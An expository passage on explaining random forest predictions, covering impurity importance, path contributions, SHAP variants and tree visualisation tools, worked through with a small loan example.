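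Part of the problem is that the gains are measured on the same in-bag records used to fit the trees. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li and Wang, 2019) showed that useless features receive more importance in deep trees than in shallow ones, and proposed recomputing the score on out-of-bag records. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers another correction that is almost as fast to compute as the standard score.

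None of this settles how to share credit between features that carry the same information. *Null importance* (2026) shows that two redundant features can both score above zero, and that the split between their scores depends on how the algorithm built the trees. If two features are nearly identical, the choice between them at each split is close to random, which changes the scores but barely changes the predictions. Importance scores therefore need many more trees to stabilise than predictions do, as Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026) note in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*

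Even an unbiased importance score describes the forest as a whole. In the loan forest, income has twice the importance of debt, but debt does more to explain the applicant's prediction of 1/3.

### Following the path

The simplest way to divide a single prediction is to follow the decision path and credit each split's feature with the change in the average label. The average at the root of tree 1 is 4/9. The income split sends the applicant to a node with an average of 4/5, so income gets 4/5 − 4/9 = +0.356. The debt split then leads to a leaf with an average of 1, so debt gets +0.200.

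Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, set this out for classification, extending an earlier method for numerical outcomes. Many people know it as the Saabas method, after Ando Saabas, who proposed it without publishing a paper. If the path of record x in tree t runs through nodes $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_d$ with average labels $\bar y_{v_k}$, the contribution of feature j is

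$$\text{FC}_j(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\ \sum_{k:\ v_{k-1} \text{ splits on } j} \left(\bar y_{v_k} - \bar y_{v_{k-1}}\right)$$

Within a tree, the changes add up to the leaf's average minus the root's. The forest's prediction therefore equals a baseline, the average of the root averages, plus each feature's contribution averaged over the trees. The loan forest's baseline is (4/9 + 4/9 + 2/5)/3 = 0.430. In tree 2, debt contributes −0.444 and income contributes 0, because the applicant's path tests only debt. In tree 3, income contributes −0.400. Averaged over the three trees, income contributes −0.015 and debt −0.081, so the prediction is 0.430 − 0.015 − 0.081 = 0.333. As with record weights, the sum matches the output of a voting forest, such as the one Palczewska and her co-authors use, only if every leaf is pure.

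A contribution near zero may mean that the feature hardly mattered or that the trees used it in opposite ways. Income's −0.015, for example, is the average of +0.356 in tree 1, 0 in tree 2 and −0.400 in tree 3.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates a more serious fault of the path method with two small trees for disease risk. In model A, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. Each leaf holds a quarter of the patients, so the average is 20. The tree tests fever first and then cough. For a patient with both, the first test raises the average to 40 and the second raises it to 80. Fever gets 20 and cough gets 40, even though the two symptoms play identical roles.

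Model B adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, so the tree now tests cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average prediction rises from 25 to 50 after the cough test and to 90 after the fever test. Cough's credit has fallen from 40 to 25 even though the model relies on it more. Impurity gains can also fall when a model relies more on a feature.

This happens because the method gives more credit to splits near the leaves. When a prediction depends on several conditions holding at once, the early tests change the average only a little and the last test makes the rest of the change. Yet the tree-building algorithm tends to put the most informative features near the root.

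### Averaging over every order

A path reveals the features in one order, the order in which the tree happens to test them. *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the winnings of a cooperative game, average over all orders. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With M features, the credit for feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

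where N is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Applied to model predictions, the results are known as SHAP values.

The calculation needs predictions for records with unknown features. When a split tests an unknown feature, *TreeSHAP*, the algorithm from the 2018 paper, sends the record down both branches and averages the results, weighting each by how many training records took that branch.

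In tree 2, the applicant's path has a single split, on debt at 45, but the branch the applicant doesn't take also tests income. With no features known, the expected prediction is 4/9. If income is known first, the calculation follows both branches of the debt split. Five of the nine loans went left, where the applicant's income of 45 leads to a prediction of 1, and four went right, where the prediction is 0, so the expectation rises to 5/9. Once debt is also known, the expectation falls to 0.

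| Order in tree 2 | Expected prediction | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.444 → 0.556 → 0 | +0.111 | −0.556 |
| Debt, then income | 0.444 → 0 → 0 | 0 | −0.444 |
| Average | | +0.056 | −0.500 |

Income therefore gets +0.056 even though the tree never tested the applicant's income, because an income of 45 would raise the expected prediction if the debt were unknown.

The same calculation for tree 1 gives income +0.400 and debt +0.156. Tree 3 uses only one feature, so the two methods give the same result for it.

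| Tree | Baseline | Income, path | Debt, path | Income, SHAP | Debt, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | +0.356 | +0.200 | +0.400 | +0.156 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0 | −0.444 | +0.056 | −0.500 |
| 3 | 0.400 | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 | 0 |
| Forest | 0.430 | −0.015 | −0.081 | +0.019 | −0.115 |

Averaging the orders changes income's contribution from −0.015 under the path method to +0.019. In tree 1 the income split is at the root, where the path method gives too little credit, and averaging adds 0.044. In tree 2 it adds 0.056. Divided by the three trees, these two increases account for the whole shift.

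Lundberg and his co-authors justify the averaging with a uniqueness result. Among methods that give each feature one number, with the numbers adding up to the prediction, only Shapley values are also *consistent*, meaning that a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The result also requires that a missing feature get no credit, a condition all the earlier methods meet. It applies once v has been chosen and does not determine which v to choose.

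They also showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between fever and cough. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. Fewer people gave more to the feature tested first, and fewer still gave more to the one tested second, as the path method does. This shows what people find fair in a tiny tree with two equal features, but not necessarily in a forest.

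The two methods can agree more closely when there are many trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (*Explainable AI for Trees*, 2019) proved that they agree in the limit of infinitely many fully grown, completely random trees on yes/no features, because the paths then cover every order of the features equally. Real forests choose splits for purity, so strong features keep appearing near the root and the bias doesn't average away completely.

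### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every order

With 100 features there are about 10^30 possible sets S, too many to try one by one. TreeSHAP works leaf by leaf instead. For each feature j that the path to a leaf tests, it needs two numbers. The number $o_j$ is 1 if the record meets all the leaf's conditions on j and 0 if it doesn't. The number $z_j$ is the fraction of training records that took the leaf's branch at the splits on j, multiplied together if there are several. When the features in S are known, the leaf's value counts with the weight

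$$\prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

The Shapley formula weights a set only by its size, so the algorithm can add up these products for all sets of the same size. Multiplying out the factors $(z_j + o_j y)$ gives those totals as coefficients, because the power of $y$ in each term is the number of known features.

Tree 2 has one leaf with a value other than 0, which requires a debt of at most 45 and an income above 30. For debt, z = 5/9 and o = 0, since the applicant fails that condition. For income, z = 4/5 and o = 1. To find income's credit, the algorithm takes the product without income's own factor, leaving 5/9 + 0·y. The sets of size 0 and size 1 each have a weight of 1/2, so the credit is

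$$(1 - 4/5) \times (1/2 \times 5/9 + 1/2 \times 0) = 1/18 = 0.056$$

as before. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the running time grows in proportion to TLD², and not exponentially with the number of features. The 2018 paper reports 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 boosted trees of depth 10 with 100 features.

Later algorithms are faster. Linear TreeSHAP, from 2022, reduces the time per tree to the order of LD, as *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compares it with TreeSHAP on text-classification models with trees up to 100 levels deep. TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per prediction, and Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87.

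Deep trees also cause rounding errors, because the calculation subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32 on one image data set. The contributions and baseline then no longer added up to the prediction, which users can easily check. Linear TreeSHAP also has stability problems.

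The alternative method assumes that each of the other features is known with probability p. In the leaf above, learning the income is then worth 1/5 × 5/9 × (1 − p) = (1 − p)/9, which again averages to 1/18 over all p between 0 and 1. For any leaf this expression is a polynomial in p, so a computer can calculate its average exactly from a few well-chosen values of p. Eight values were enough to reach machine precision, even in very deep trees. On 12 boosted models the new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and the boosting library XGBoost has adopted it.

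These algorithms all compute the same quantity, so neither speed nor numerical accuracy has any bearing on whether that quantity is the right one.

### What "unknown" means

The quantity v(S) depends on what the calculation does with unknown features, and there are three common choices.

*Path-dependent* SHAP, the version described so far, uses the record counts stored in the tree. *Background* SHAP, also known as interventional or marginal SHAP, fills in the unknown features with values from a set of reference records, runs the model on each hybrid record and averages the results. *Conditional* or observational SHAP averages the predictions only over records that share the known values. No loan in the training data has an income of exactly 45, so this version needs another model to estimate the average.

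The background version explains why the model's output differs from its output for a particular set of reference records. The user has to choose these records, and the choice can matter more than the algorithm, as the applicant's figures show.

| Method | Baseline | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path method | 0.430 | −0.015 | −0.081 |
| Path-dependent SHAP | 0.430 | +0.019 | −0.115 |
| Background: all nine loans | 0.407 | +0.037 | −0.111 |
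| Background: the four repaid loans | 0.917 | −0.250 | −0.333 |

The applicant's income counts slightly in their favour when compared with all nine past borrowers, but heavily against them when compared with the four who repaid, whose incomes average 57.5. A refused applicant who asks why others got a loan probably wants the comparison with those who repaid.

Path-dependent SHAP needs no reference records, but it is unclear exactly what it estimates. Although its inventors describe it as an estimate of the conditional version, the counts at a node reflect only the splits above it. In tree 1, the debt split comes after the income split, so the calculation uses the debts of people with incomes above 32.5. In tree 2, the debt split is at the root, so the calculation uses everyone's debts, even when income is known.

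The result therefore depends on the order of the splits, even between trees that make identical predictions. A tree that tested debt at 55 and then income at 32.5 would predict the same as tree 1 for every possible borrower. Path-dependent SHAP gives the applicant's income +0.400 in tree 1 and +0.381 in the reversed tree. The path method gives +0.356 and +0.429. Background SHAP with all nine loans gives +0.389 for both. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that, in general, the path method and path-dependent SHAP depend on how the tree is built, while the background and conditional versions depend only on its predictions.

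In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that when features are correlated, path-dependent values can remain inaccurate estimates of the background version, however much data is available. In a 2025 version of the paper, they split the predictions of boosted models on 96 data sets into effects of single features and of combinations. On 33 of the data sets, the path-dependent approach misjudged the importance of at least one leading effect by more than 30%, compared with a calculation that used the full background data. A calculation with only 100 background records did so on nine. The comparison covers the components that make up SHAP values, not the SHAP values themselves, but it suggests that a modest reference set is better than none.

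Speed was the main reason to prefer the path-dependent version, but its advantage has shrunk. With 8,000 records to explain and 8,000 background records, the background method in the standard SHAP software took 295 seconds for a small boosted model. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, took 1.26 seconds, and path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09. However, FastPD's running time rises steeply with depth, so it suits shallow boosted trees better than the fully grown trees of a forest.

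### Correlated features

Background SHAP builds hybrid records. When features are correlated, some of these records describe people who could not exist, such as a borrower with a tiny income and a very large mortgage. The forest has no training data near such records, so its predictions for them are arbitrary, but SHAP still averages them in.

Conditional SHAP avoids these hybrids but can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose a lender stores income in both euros and dollars, and the forest splits only on the euro column. Both columns are equally informative about the prediction, so conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them. Background SHAP gives the dollar column no credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees apply to the conditional version only if the features are independent.

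Liu and colleagues distinguish two purposes that help to decide between the background and conditional versions. Someone who wants to understand the model itself can reasonably ask how it behaves on unrealistic records, because that is part of its behaviour, but using such records to learn about the world requires further assumptions. An applicant asking about a lender's forest wants to understand the model, which favours the background version. An auditor who suspects that the forest uses one feature as a stand-in for another has more reason to look at the conditional version as well.

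### Credit where none seems due

Another objection is that SHAP values can contradict logic. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a tree with two yes/no features. If feature 1 is 1, the prediction is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the prediction is 3/2 when feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. For a record with both features equal to 1, feature 1 alone determines the prediction, so it is a sufficient reason and feature 2 is irrelevant. But the SHAP values are 0 for feature 1 and +0.25 for feature 2.

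If all four combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is 3/4. Learning feature 1 first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. Learning feature 2 first raises it to 5/4, and feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. The gain and loss cancel, so feature 1's average contribution is zero. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) describes how to build such cases by choosing leaf values in parts of the tree that the record never reaches. The applicant's +0.056 for income in tree 2 is a mild natural example, because a debt of 50 alone determines that tree's prediction.

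A sufficient reason lists what guarantees the prediction, whereas SHAP values divide the gap between the prediction and an average. In the example the gap is 1/4, and feature 2 does push the expectation up. But the value of 0 for feature 1 is still a poor guide for a reader, who will take it to mean that feature 1 didn't matter.

Liu and colleagues offer a better solution, which is to report the interaction separately. Feature 1 alone has an effect of +1/4, feature 2 alone has +1/2, and their interaction is −1/2. SHAP values give each feature half of the interaction, which reduces feature 1's value from +1/4 to 0. Listing the three parts separately makes it clear that feature 1 matters. The explanation gets longer, though, because the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features.

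Létoffé and colleagues keep one number per feature but change the game. In their version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are enough to fix the prediction and 0 otherwise. In tree 2, debt then gets all the credit. For the forest's majority vote against the applicant, neither feature is sufficient alone, so each gets 1/2. These scores reflect which features are enough to fix the prediction, but they no longer show whether a feature pushed it up or down, or by how much. No efficient exact algorithm is known, so their program, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency only against a sample of records.

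They compared how nuSHAP and the SHAP software rank features, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common at the top. They report essentially no correlation, which fits the three boosted models, where the average score ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, but not the two single decision trees, where it was 0.84 and about 0.7. They also used general-purpose SHAP estimators instead of TreeSHAP. The results show that the choice of game affects the ranking a good deal, but they can't show which ranking is more useful.

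### Small contributions and causes

Even when the method is fixed, a small contribution can change sign if the training data changes slightly. With the splits held fixed, a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this to calculate how far a SHAP value could move if a few extra records with unknown labels landed in the leaves. Suppose one more loan, not repaid, joined the applicant's leaf in tree 1 but was not in the samples for trees 2 and 3. The leaf's value would fall from 1 to 4/5, and income's credit in that tree would fall from 0.400 to 0.320. Over the forest, income's contribution would go from +0.019 to −0.008. Anyone who shows the applicant a signed figure this close to zero should also show a range.

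A feature's contribution is also a poor guide to how the prediction would change if the feature's value changed. Income contributes only +0.019 for this applicant, but with the same debt, an income of 60 would raise the prediction from 1/3 to 2/3, and an income of 30 would lower it to 0. Running the forest on changed values shows which changes would give a different prediction.

Even that shows only how the forest would respond, not whether the borrower would be more likely to repay. The background version is called "interventional", which can be confusing here because the intervention is on the model's inputs. *Do-Shapley values*, the subject of *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), instead define v(S) by interventions in the world, so they require a causal model of how income, debt and repayment affect one another. Neither the nine loans nor the forest grown from them provides such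 a model.

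## Drawing the flow of data through one tree

Record weights and feature contributions describe a prediction as a column of numbers, while a drawing of the tree shows the splits and can show records moving through them. The simplest drawing, a *node-link diagram*, puts each split in a box, joins the boxes with lines and prints the predicted label at each leaf. The diagram of tree 1 in the loan example has two boxes and three leaves. The leaf based only on record 6 looks the same as the leaves that hold four loans each.

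Parr and Grover's *How to visualize decision trees* describes dtreeviz, a Python library that adds the missing information. *Understanding the Forest*, by Maçãs, Campos and Lourenço, summarises what Parr and Grover think a drawing should include: the feature and threshold at each split, the number of records of each class that reach the node, and the size and purity of the leaves. If a tree has many tiny leaves, it may have overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental patterns in its training data.

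### Bands of records

*BaobabView* (van den Elzen and van Wijk, 2011), a program for growing, pruning and inspecting trees by hand, draws the records as a flow. In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) call such flows the dominant way to draw a single tree and cite BaobabView for the approach, though one of them, Stef van den Elzen, also designed BaobabView. Maçãs and colleagues think treemaps are more common than flows.

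BaobabView draws the link between a node and its child as a band whose width is proportional to the number of records that take that branch. The band is divided into coloured strips, one for each class, and each strip's width is proportional to the number of those records in its class. Children with lower values of the split feature sit to the left of those with higher values.

Each node is a rectangle. At the top is the condition that led there, in plain text, followed by a horizontal bar that shows the mix of classes. Below the bar, the program plots the node's records from the minimum to the maximum of the split feature. The preferred plot is a *Streamgraph*, in which each class is a coloured layer that is thickest where its records are concentrated. A dashed line marks the threshold, and small bars on either side show exactly how many records of each class go left and right. The user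 can drag the line and watch the counts change.

For tree 1, a band nine units wide starts at the root, with five units in the colour for unpaid loans and four in the colour for repaid ones. The income axis runs from 15 to 80, with a dashed line at 32.5, about a quarter of the way along. Four unpaid units go left to a leaf. The other five units go right, four of them repaid and one a thin unpaid strip for record 6. The next node's debt axis runs from 20 to 70, with the line at 55. The four repaid units go left and record 6 goes right. The repaid leaf therefore lies between the two unpaid ones, so record 6's strip has to cross the repaid band on its way down.

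The plots inside the nodes reveal a gap in the debts that the bands cannot show. No loan in the lower node has a debt between 40 and 70, and the threshold of 55 is only the midpoint of that gap. The applicant's debt of 50 falls inside it. With a threshold of 45, the tree would fit the nine loans just as well but refuse the applicant. A Streamgraph's smooth layers might blur such a gap, but BaobabView can draw a dot for each record on top of them, which is safer in a small node.

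Large trees have no room for these plots, so BaobabView has a separate layout that drops them, keeps the text of the conditions and draws each class as a continuous stream from root to leaf. On data about vehicles, the streams for buses and vans separate cleanly from the rest, while part of the Opel stream ends in leaves that predict Saab. Van den Elzen and van Wijk also drew a 154-node tree that predicts which of 22 sites in the body a tumour started in. Lung and breast tumours formed thick streams that hardly divided, but the streams for rectum and stomach tumours were tangled.

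The tangle in the drawing shows only that this tree fails to separate the two tumours. Van den Elzen and van Wijk took it to mean that the tumours are similar and hard to separate, which may be right, but a greedy tree can also miss a pattern that needs two splits. Twenty-two classes are also more than most readers can tell apart by colour. Sondag and colleagues observe that most drawings of trees and forests depend on colour for classes or features, which limits how far they scale.

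The drawing can also guide a person who is building a tree. Van den Elzen and van Wijk built one by hand to classify 2,310 image patches into seven classes. At a node with 2, 28 and 25 records of three classes, the algorithm proposed splitting off the 2 records, but they chose to separate the two larger classes. Their finished tree had 29 nodes and correctly classified 93.2% of the held-out patches, compared with 94.5% for an automatically built tree with 75 nodes. This comparison used one data set, and van den Elzen and van Wijk had designed the tool they were using.

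### Other drawings of the same tree

The dtreeviz library adds a histogram of the feature's values, coloured by class, to each split in the node-link diagram. For tree 1, this would clearly show the gap in the debts. KDnuggets' *Beautiful decision tree visualizations with dtreeviz* (2021) argues that the histogram gives a better sense of a split than its Gini score does. But each histogram needs space for its axis and labels, and the tumour tree has 66 splits. The library can omit the histograms, but the result is the plain diagram with its uninformative leaves.

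An *icicle plot* replaces lines with stacked blocks. Tree 1 becomes a block nine units wide, with blocks of four and five units beneath it and blocks of four and one beneath the five. All blocks share one scale, so a reader can easily compare any two leaves. However, blocks get narrower with depth. If 10,000 records share a plot 1,000 pixels wide, a leaf with five records is half a pixel across, and the splits above it may be too narrow for a label. Van den Elzen and van Wijk preferred icicle plots for showing node sizes but chose bands because they wanted to put a plot in every node. Bands also become too thin to see in a large data set.

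An earlier tool by Mihael Ankerst and colleagues filled the blocks of an icicle plot with one coloured pixel per record. This makes the drawing very compact, but the pixels sit side by side however far apart the records' values are. The debts of 40 and 70 would be next to each other, so the plot would not show the gap that matters to the applicant.

A *treemap* divides a rectangle into smaller rectangles, one for each branch, and divides those again. Sondag and colleagues describe TreePOD, a tool for choosing among candidate trees, which draws treemaps where each pixel is one record, coloured by class. Tree 1 would be a patch of four unpaid pixels, another of four repaid pixels and a single unpaid one. A stray colour in a leaf stands out even when there are thousands of records. However, the reader has to infer the tree from the nesting, and the thresholds are missing. TreePOD uses treemaps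 for an overview and switches to BaobabView's flow diagram when a user wants to examine one tree.

A *scatterplot* works well for tree 1 because the tree has only two features. With income on one axis and debt on the other, the tree's splits appear as a vertical line at 32.5 and, to its right, a horizontal line at 55. The applicant is a point just below the horizontal line, in an empty stretch between record 7 and record 6. A tree with ten features would need 45 scatterplots to cover every pair. Sondag and colleagues describe a method that draws one scatterplot for each level of the tree and connects each record's dots with lines, but they found that the crossing lines made the splits hard to follow.

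| Form | Size of a branch | Threshold within the feature's range | Route to a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | width of the band | shown if the nodes have room for plots | follow the band |
| Node-link with histograms | height of the bars | shown | follow the line |
| Icicle plot | width of the block | usually missing | read straight down |
| Pixel treemap | number of pixels | missing | infer it from the nesting |
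| Scatterplot for each level | number of dots | shown as a line | trace the record from plot to plot |

### Whose records fill the drawing

A flow diagram needs a tree and a set of records to send through it. Changing the records changes the diagram's widths and colours but not the tree's thresholds or predictions. Most drawings use the training records, which make almost any fully grown tree look accurate.

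Tree 3 of the loan example, which splits once, on income at 52.5, is a good test because it has out-of-bag records. Its five in-bag loans put three unpaid loans in the left leaf and two repaid loans in the right, so the tree looks perfect. Of the four out-of-bag loans, three reach the left leaf. Two are unpaid, but the third, record 5, was repaid, so the tree misclassifies it.

A drawing of all nine loans would mix the two groups. This can happen when a program recomputes record weights from the full training set. It would show neither the sample the tree learned from nor a fair test of the tree.

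Test records can leave branches empty. Only one of the nine training loans reached the leaf in tree 1 for incomes above 32.5 and debts above 55. If one in nine new borrowers belongs there, the chance that none of ten new borrowers reaches it is (8/9)^10, or about 31%. An empty branch in a drawing of test records is therefore not evidence for or against that branch's prediction.

According to KDnuggets, a dtreeviz user can draw the test data by passing it to the same function. BaobabView can load other data sets into a finished tree, which van den Elzen and van Wijk recommend for detecting overfitting. It also shows two *confusion matrices*, which count the records of each true class by the class the tree predicts. One covers the training data and the other covers a *prune set*, records set aside for deciding which branches to cut. Hovering over a cell of misclassified records highlights the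 nodes responsible for the mistakes. In pruning mode, BaobabView enlarges the nodes whose subtrees could be removed to improve accuracy on the prune set.

Someone who keeps pruning a tree until it does well on the prune set has fitted the tree to that set too, so a fair estimate of accuracy needs records that were not used to grow or prune the tree. Van den Elzen and van Wijk set aside 30% of the image patches for this purpose.

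When the two sets differ in size, the bands should show shares rather than counts, or the smaller set's bands will look thinner because it has fewer records. The tree windows in *TimberTrek* (2022), another tool for choosing among candidate trees, already show shares of the training data. The width of each node shows the percentage of records that reach it, and the opacity of a leaf shows its accuracy.

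### The thickness of one record's path

To explain one prediction, a tool can highlight the record's path or hide everything else. The dtreeviz library does both. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses it to trace single records through the trees of a forest. For the applicant, the highlighted path in tree 1 narrows from nine loans to five and then to four.

The leaf's label is based on only four past loans, all of them repaid. Van den Elzen and van Wijk warn that leaves with few records are likely to overfit, and their layout pushes thin branches to the edge of the drawing, where they are easy to find. If 70% of such borrowers repay, four picked at random would all repay 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so the pure leaf is weak evidence that the true rate is near 100%. Forty picked at random would all repay less than once in a million times. These figures overstate the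 evidence, because the algorithm picked thresholds that made the leaf pure.

A thick path can still be unreliable. The applicant's path in tree 2 also ends in a leaf of four loans with the same label, but those loans went unpaid, so two paths that are equally thick at the end and equally pure give opposite predictions. Thickness also doesn't show how far the applicant is from a threshold. Borrowers with debts of 54 and 5 follow the same band in tree 1, although the first is in the empty gap and the second is on the same side of it as all the repaid loans.

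Bootstrap sampling can also make a leaf's support look stronger than it is. If a drawing counts in-bag copies, a leaf drawn four records wide may hold only two borrowers, each sampled twice. Users should check whether the widths count copies or distinct records before treating a thick band as strong support.

### Tests with readers

Van den Elzen and van Wijk showed BaobabView to three experts on decision trees, who liked it, but they ran no formal user study. They expected such a study to be difficult because the tool aims at insight and confidence as well as accuracy. Existing experiments cover other kinds of drawing.

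The most relevant study is a survey by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, which asked 98 questions about trees that classify animals. Sixty-nine people took part, and 52 answered every question. They classified animals, checked statements against a tree and looked for unusual cases, while the program recorded their times and mistakes. The depth of the deepest leaf that a question required affected speed most, and the number of leaves in the whole tree mattered less. This supports showing only the path when a reader wants to understand one prediction, although the survey did not test path-only drawings.

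When people had to find an unusual property of a class, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students.

The respondents then compared pairs of drawings on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means one drawing is much easier to understand than the other.

| Preferred drawing | Compared with | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured node-link diagram | plain text | 2.31 |
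| Tree with 4 leaves | tree with 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for features and classes | meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Coloured node-link diagram | plainer node-link diagram | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | random order | 0.56 |

These are opinions, and Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have been biased towards the coloured style because they had already spent most of the survey with it. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, so the results may not carry over to trees with hundreds.

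Woodburn, Yang and Marriott (2019), in *Interactive Visualisation of Hierarchical Quantitative Data*, timed 12 people using an icicle plot, a semicircular version of it and a treemap. The plots showed a much larger hierarchy, with 7,548 nodes and 15 levels, which was a catalogue of categories and not a decision tree. Participants took 32.6 seconds on average to reach a given node with the icicle plot and 53.0 seconds with the treemap. Working out how two nodes were related took 20.0 seconds with the icicle plot and 44.2 seconds with the treemap. Following a decision path is a similar task, so treemaps are probably a bad choice for explaining individual predictions. There was no clear difference between the plots when people judged which of two nodes was larger, perhaps because all the plots included a scale.

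Showing the number of records inside a node raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a node near the root may hold a thousand times as many as a leaf. Maçãs and colleagues tried *horizon bars*, which cut a tall bar into pieces and overlay them in darker shades so that small values remain visible. In a test with 11 people, ordinary bars worked better when the differences were easy to see, and horizon bars worked slightly better when the values were close. The colours of the overlaid pieces were too alike, which may partly explain the horizon bars' poor result.

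## Visual tools for a whole forest

Flow diagrams work for one tree, but a forest has hundreds, and they are usually deep. In *RuleExplorer*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a forest of 200 trees on credit card applications from fewer than 700 people, and its paths formed 7,085 rules. Drawing the trees side by side is practical only when they are few and small. Sondag and colleagues mention a system that draws trees of at most five levels as a grid of icicle plots. For most forests, a tool has to merge or hide some of the detail, and designers have tried merging paths, rules, records and whole trees.

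The loan forest is small enough that we can check by hand what each choice loses. The task is to explain why the forest votes against the applicant, who has an income of 45 and a debt of 50. The three trees contain eight rules, and the applicant meets the conditions of the three in bold. Tree 3 used a sample of only five of the nine loans, so its two leaves hold five loans in total.

| Rule | Income | Debt | Prediction | In-bag loans in the leaf |
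|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | at most 32.5 | any | not repaid | 4 |
| **1b** | above 32.5 | at most 55 | repaid | 4 |
| 1c | above 32.5 | above 55 | not repaid | 1 |
| **2a** | any | above 45 | not repaid | 4 |
| 2b | at most 30 | at most 45 | not repaid | 1 |
| 2c | above 30 | at most 45 | repaid | 4 |
| **3a** | at most 52.5 | any | not repaid | 3 |
| 3b | above 52.5 | any | repaid | 2 |

### Merging the paths of one prediction

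The applicant's record follows one path in each tree, so it follows 500 paths in a forest of 500 trees. *iForest* (2018) introduced a tool that summarises these paths, with separate views of the features, the paths and the data. Maçãs and colleagues describe two of its displays, a map that places similar paths close together and a histogram of the feature ranges at each level of the trees. The tool also joins the paths into a flow that runs from feature to feature.

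For the applicant, the merged flow would start with two trees that test income and one that tests debt. One of the income trees then tests debt and predicts repayment, while the other stops after testing income and predicts no repayment. A reader can see that the trees disagree and that both features matter. The merged ranges also show how little the applicant's income and debt can change without altering a path, because all three paths stay the same only for incomes from 32.5 to 52.5 and debts from 45 to 55.

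But the merged ranges don't show which limits come from the same tree. The lower limit on income comes from tree 1, which predicts repayment, and the upper limit comes from tree 3, which predicts no repayment. Someone who reads the range as one condition would miss that its two ends come from trees with opposite predictions.

*VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2021) points out that iForest handles only two classes and that its flow diagram gets crowded as the paths multiply, a problem that merging paths only partly solves. *Random Forest Similarity Maps* (Mazumdar, Popolin Neto and Paulovich, 2021) objects that iForest shows the paths for one prediction without the rest of the forest, so the user can't tell whether those paths have more or less support than the others. In the loan forest, the applicant's three rules are supported by four, four and three loans, while rules 1c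 and 2b are supported by one each. The trees' disagreement about the applicant therefore doesn't come from the rules with the least support.

### Putting the rules in a table

Popolin Neto and Paulovich's ExMatrix gives each rule a row and each feature a column. If a rule tests a feature, the cell holds a bar that spans the values the rule allows, in the colour of the predicted class. Otherwise the cell is blank. Extra columns show how many training records a rule covers and how pure its leaf is. The table of loan rules above is roughly an ExMatrix display with words instead of bars.

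Decision paths are easier to compare in a table than in a set of tree diagrams because each feature stays in the same place. The table also combines repeated tests of one feature into a single interval, which readers of a tree diagram have to work out from limits at nodes that may be far apart.

To explain one prediction, ExMatrix keeps only one row per tree and adds a column with the running vote. If the applicant's rows are in the order 1b, 2a, 3a, the share of votes for repayment goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. If the order is 2a, 3a, 1b, it goes from 0 to 0 to 1/3, and a line after the second row shows that the third can no longer change the decision. The line's position depends on how the user sorted the rows, so the rules above it are not necessarily the most important ones.

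Another view lists, for each tree, the smallest change to the record that would alter that tree's answer. It measures each change as a share of the feature's range, which in the loan data is 65 for income and 50 for debt.

| Tree | Present answer | Smallest change that reverses it | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | debt rises by just over 5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | not repaid | debt falls by 5 | 0.10 |
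| 3 | not repaid | income rises by just over 7.5 | 0.12 |

The reader still has to work out how these changes affect the vote. Lowering the debt to 45 would switch tree 2's vote to repayment and leave tree 1's unchanged, so the forest would predict repayment. Raising the debt above 55 would remove the only current vote for repayment.

The table for one prediction grows only with the number of trees, but the table for the whole forest grows with the number of rules. One forest used with ExMatrix had 128 fully grown trees and 3,278 rules, so its table had more rows than a 4K screen has lines of pixels. ExMatrix lets the user filter the rules, usually by removing those that cover few records.

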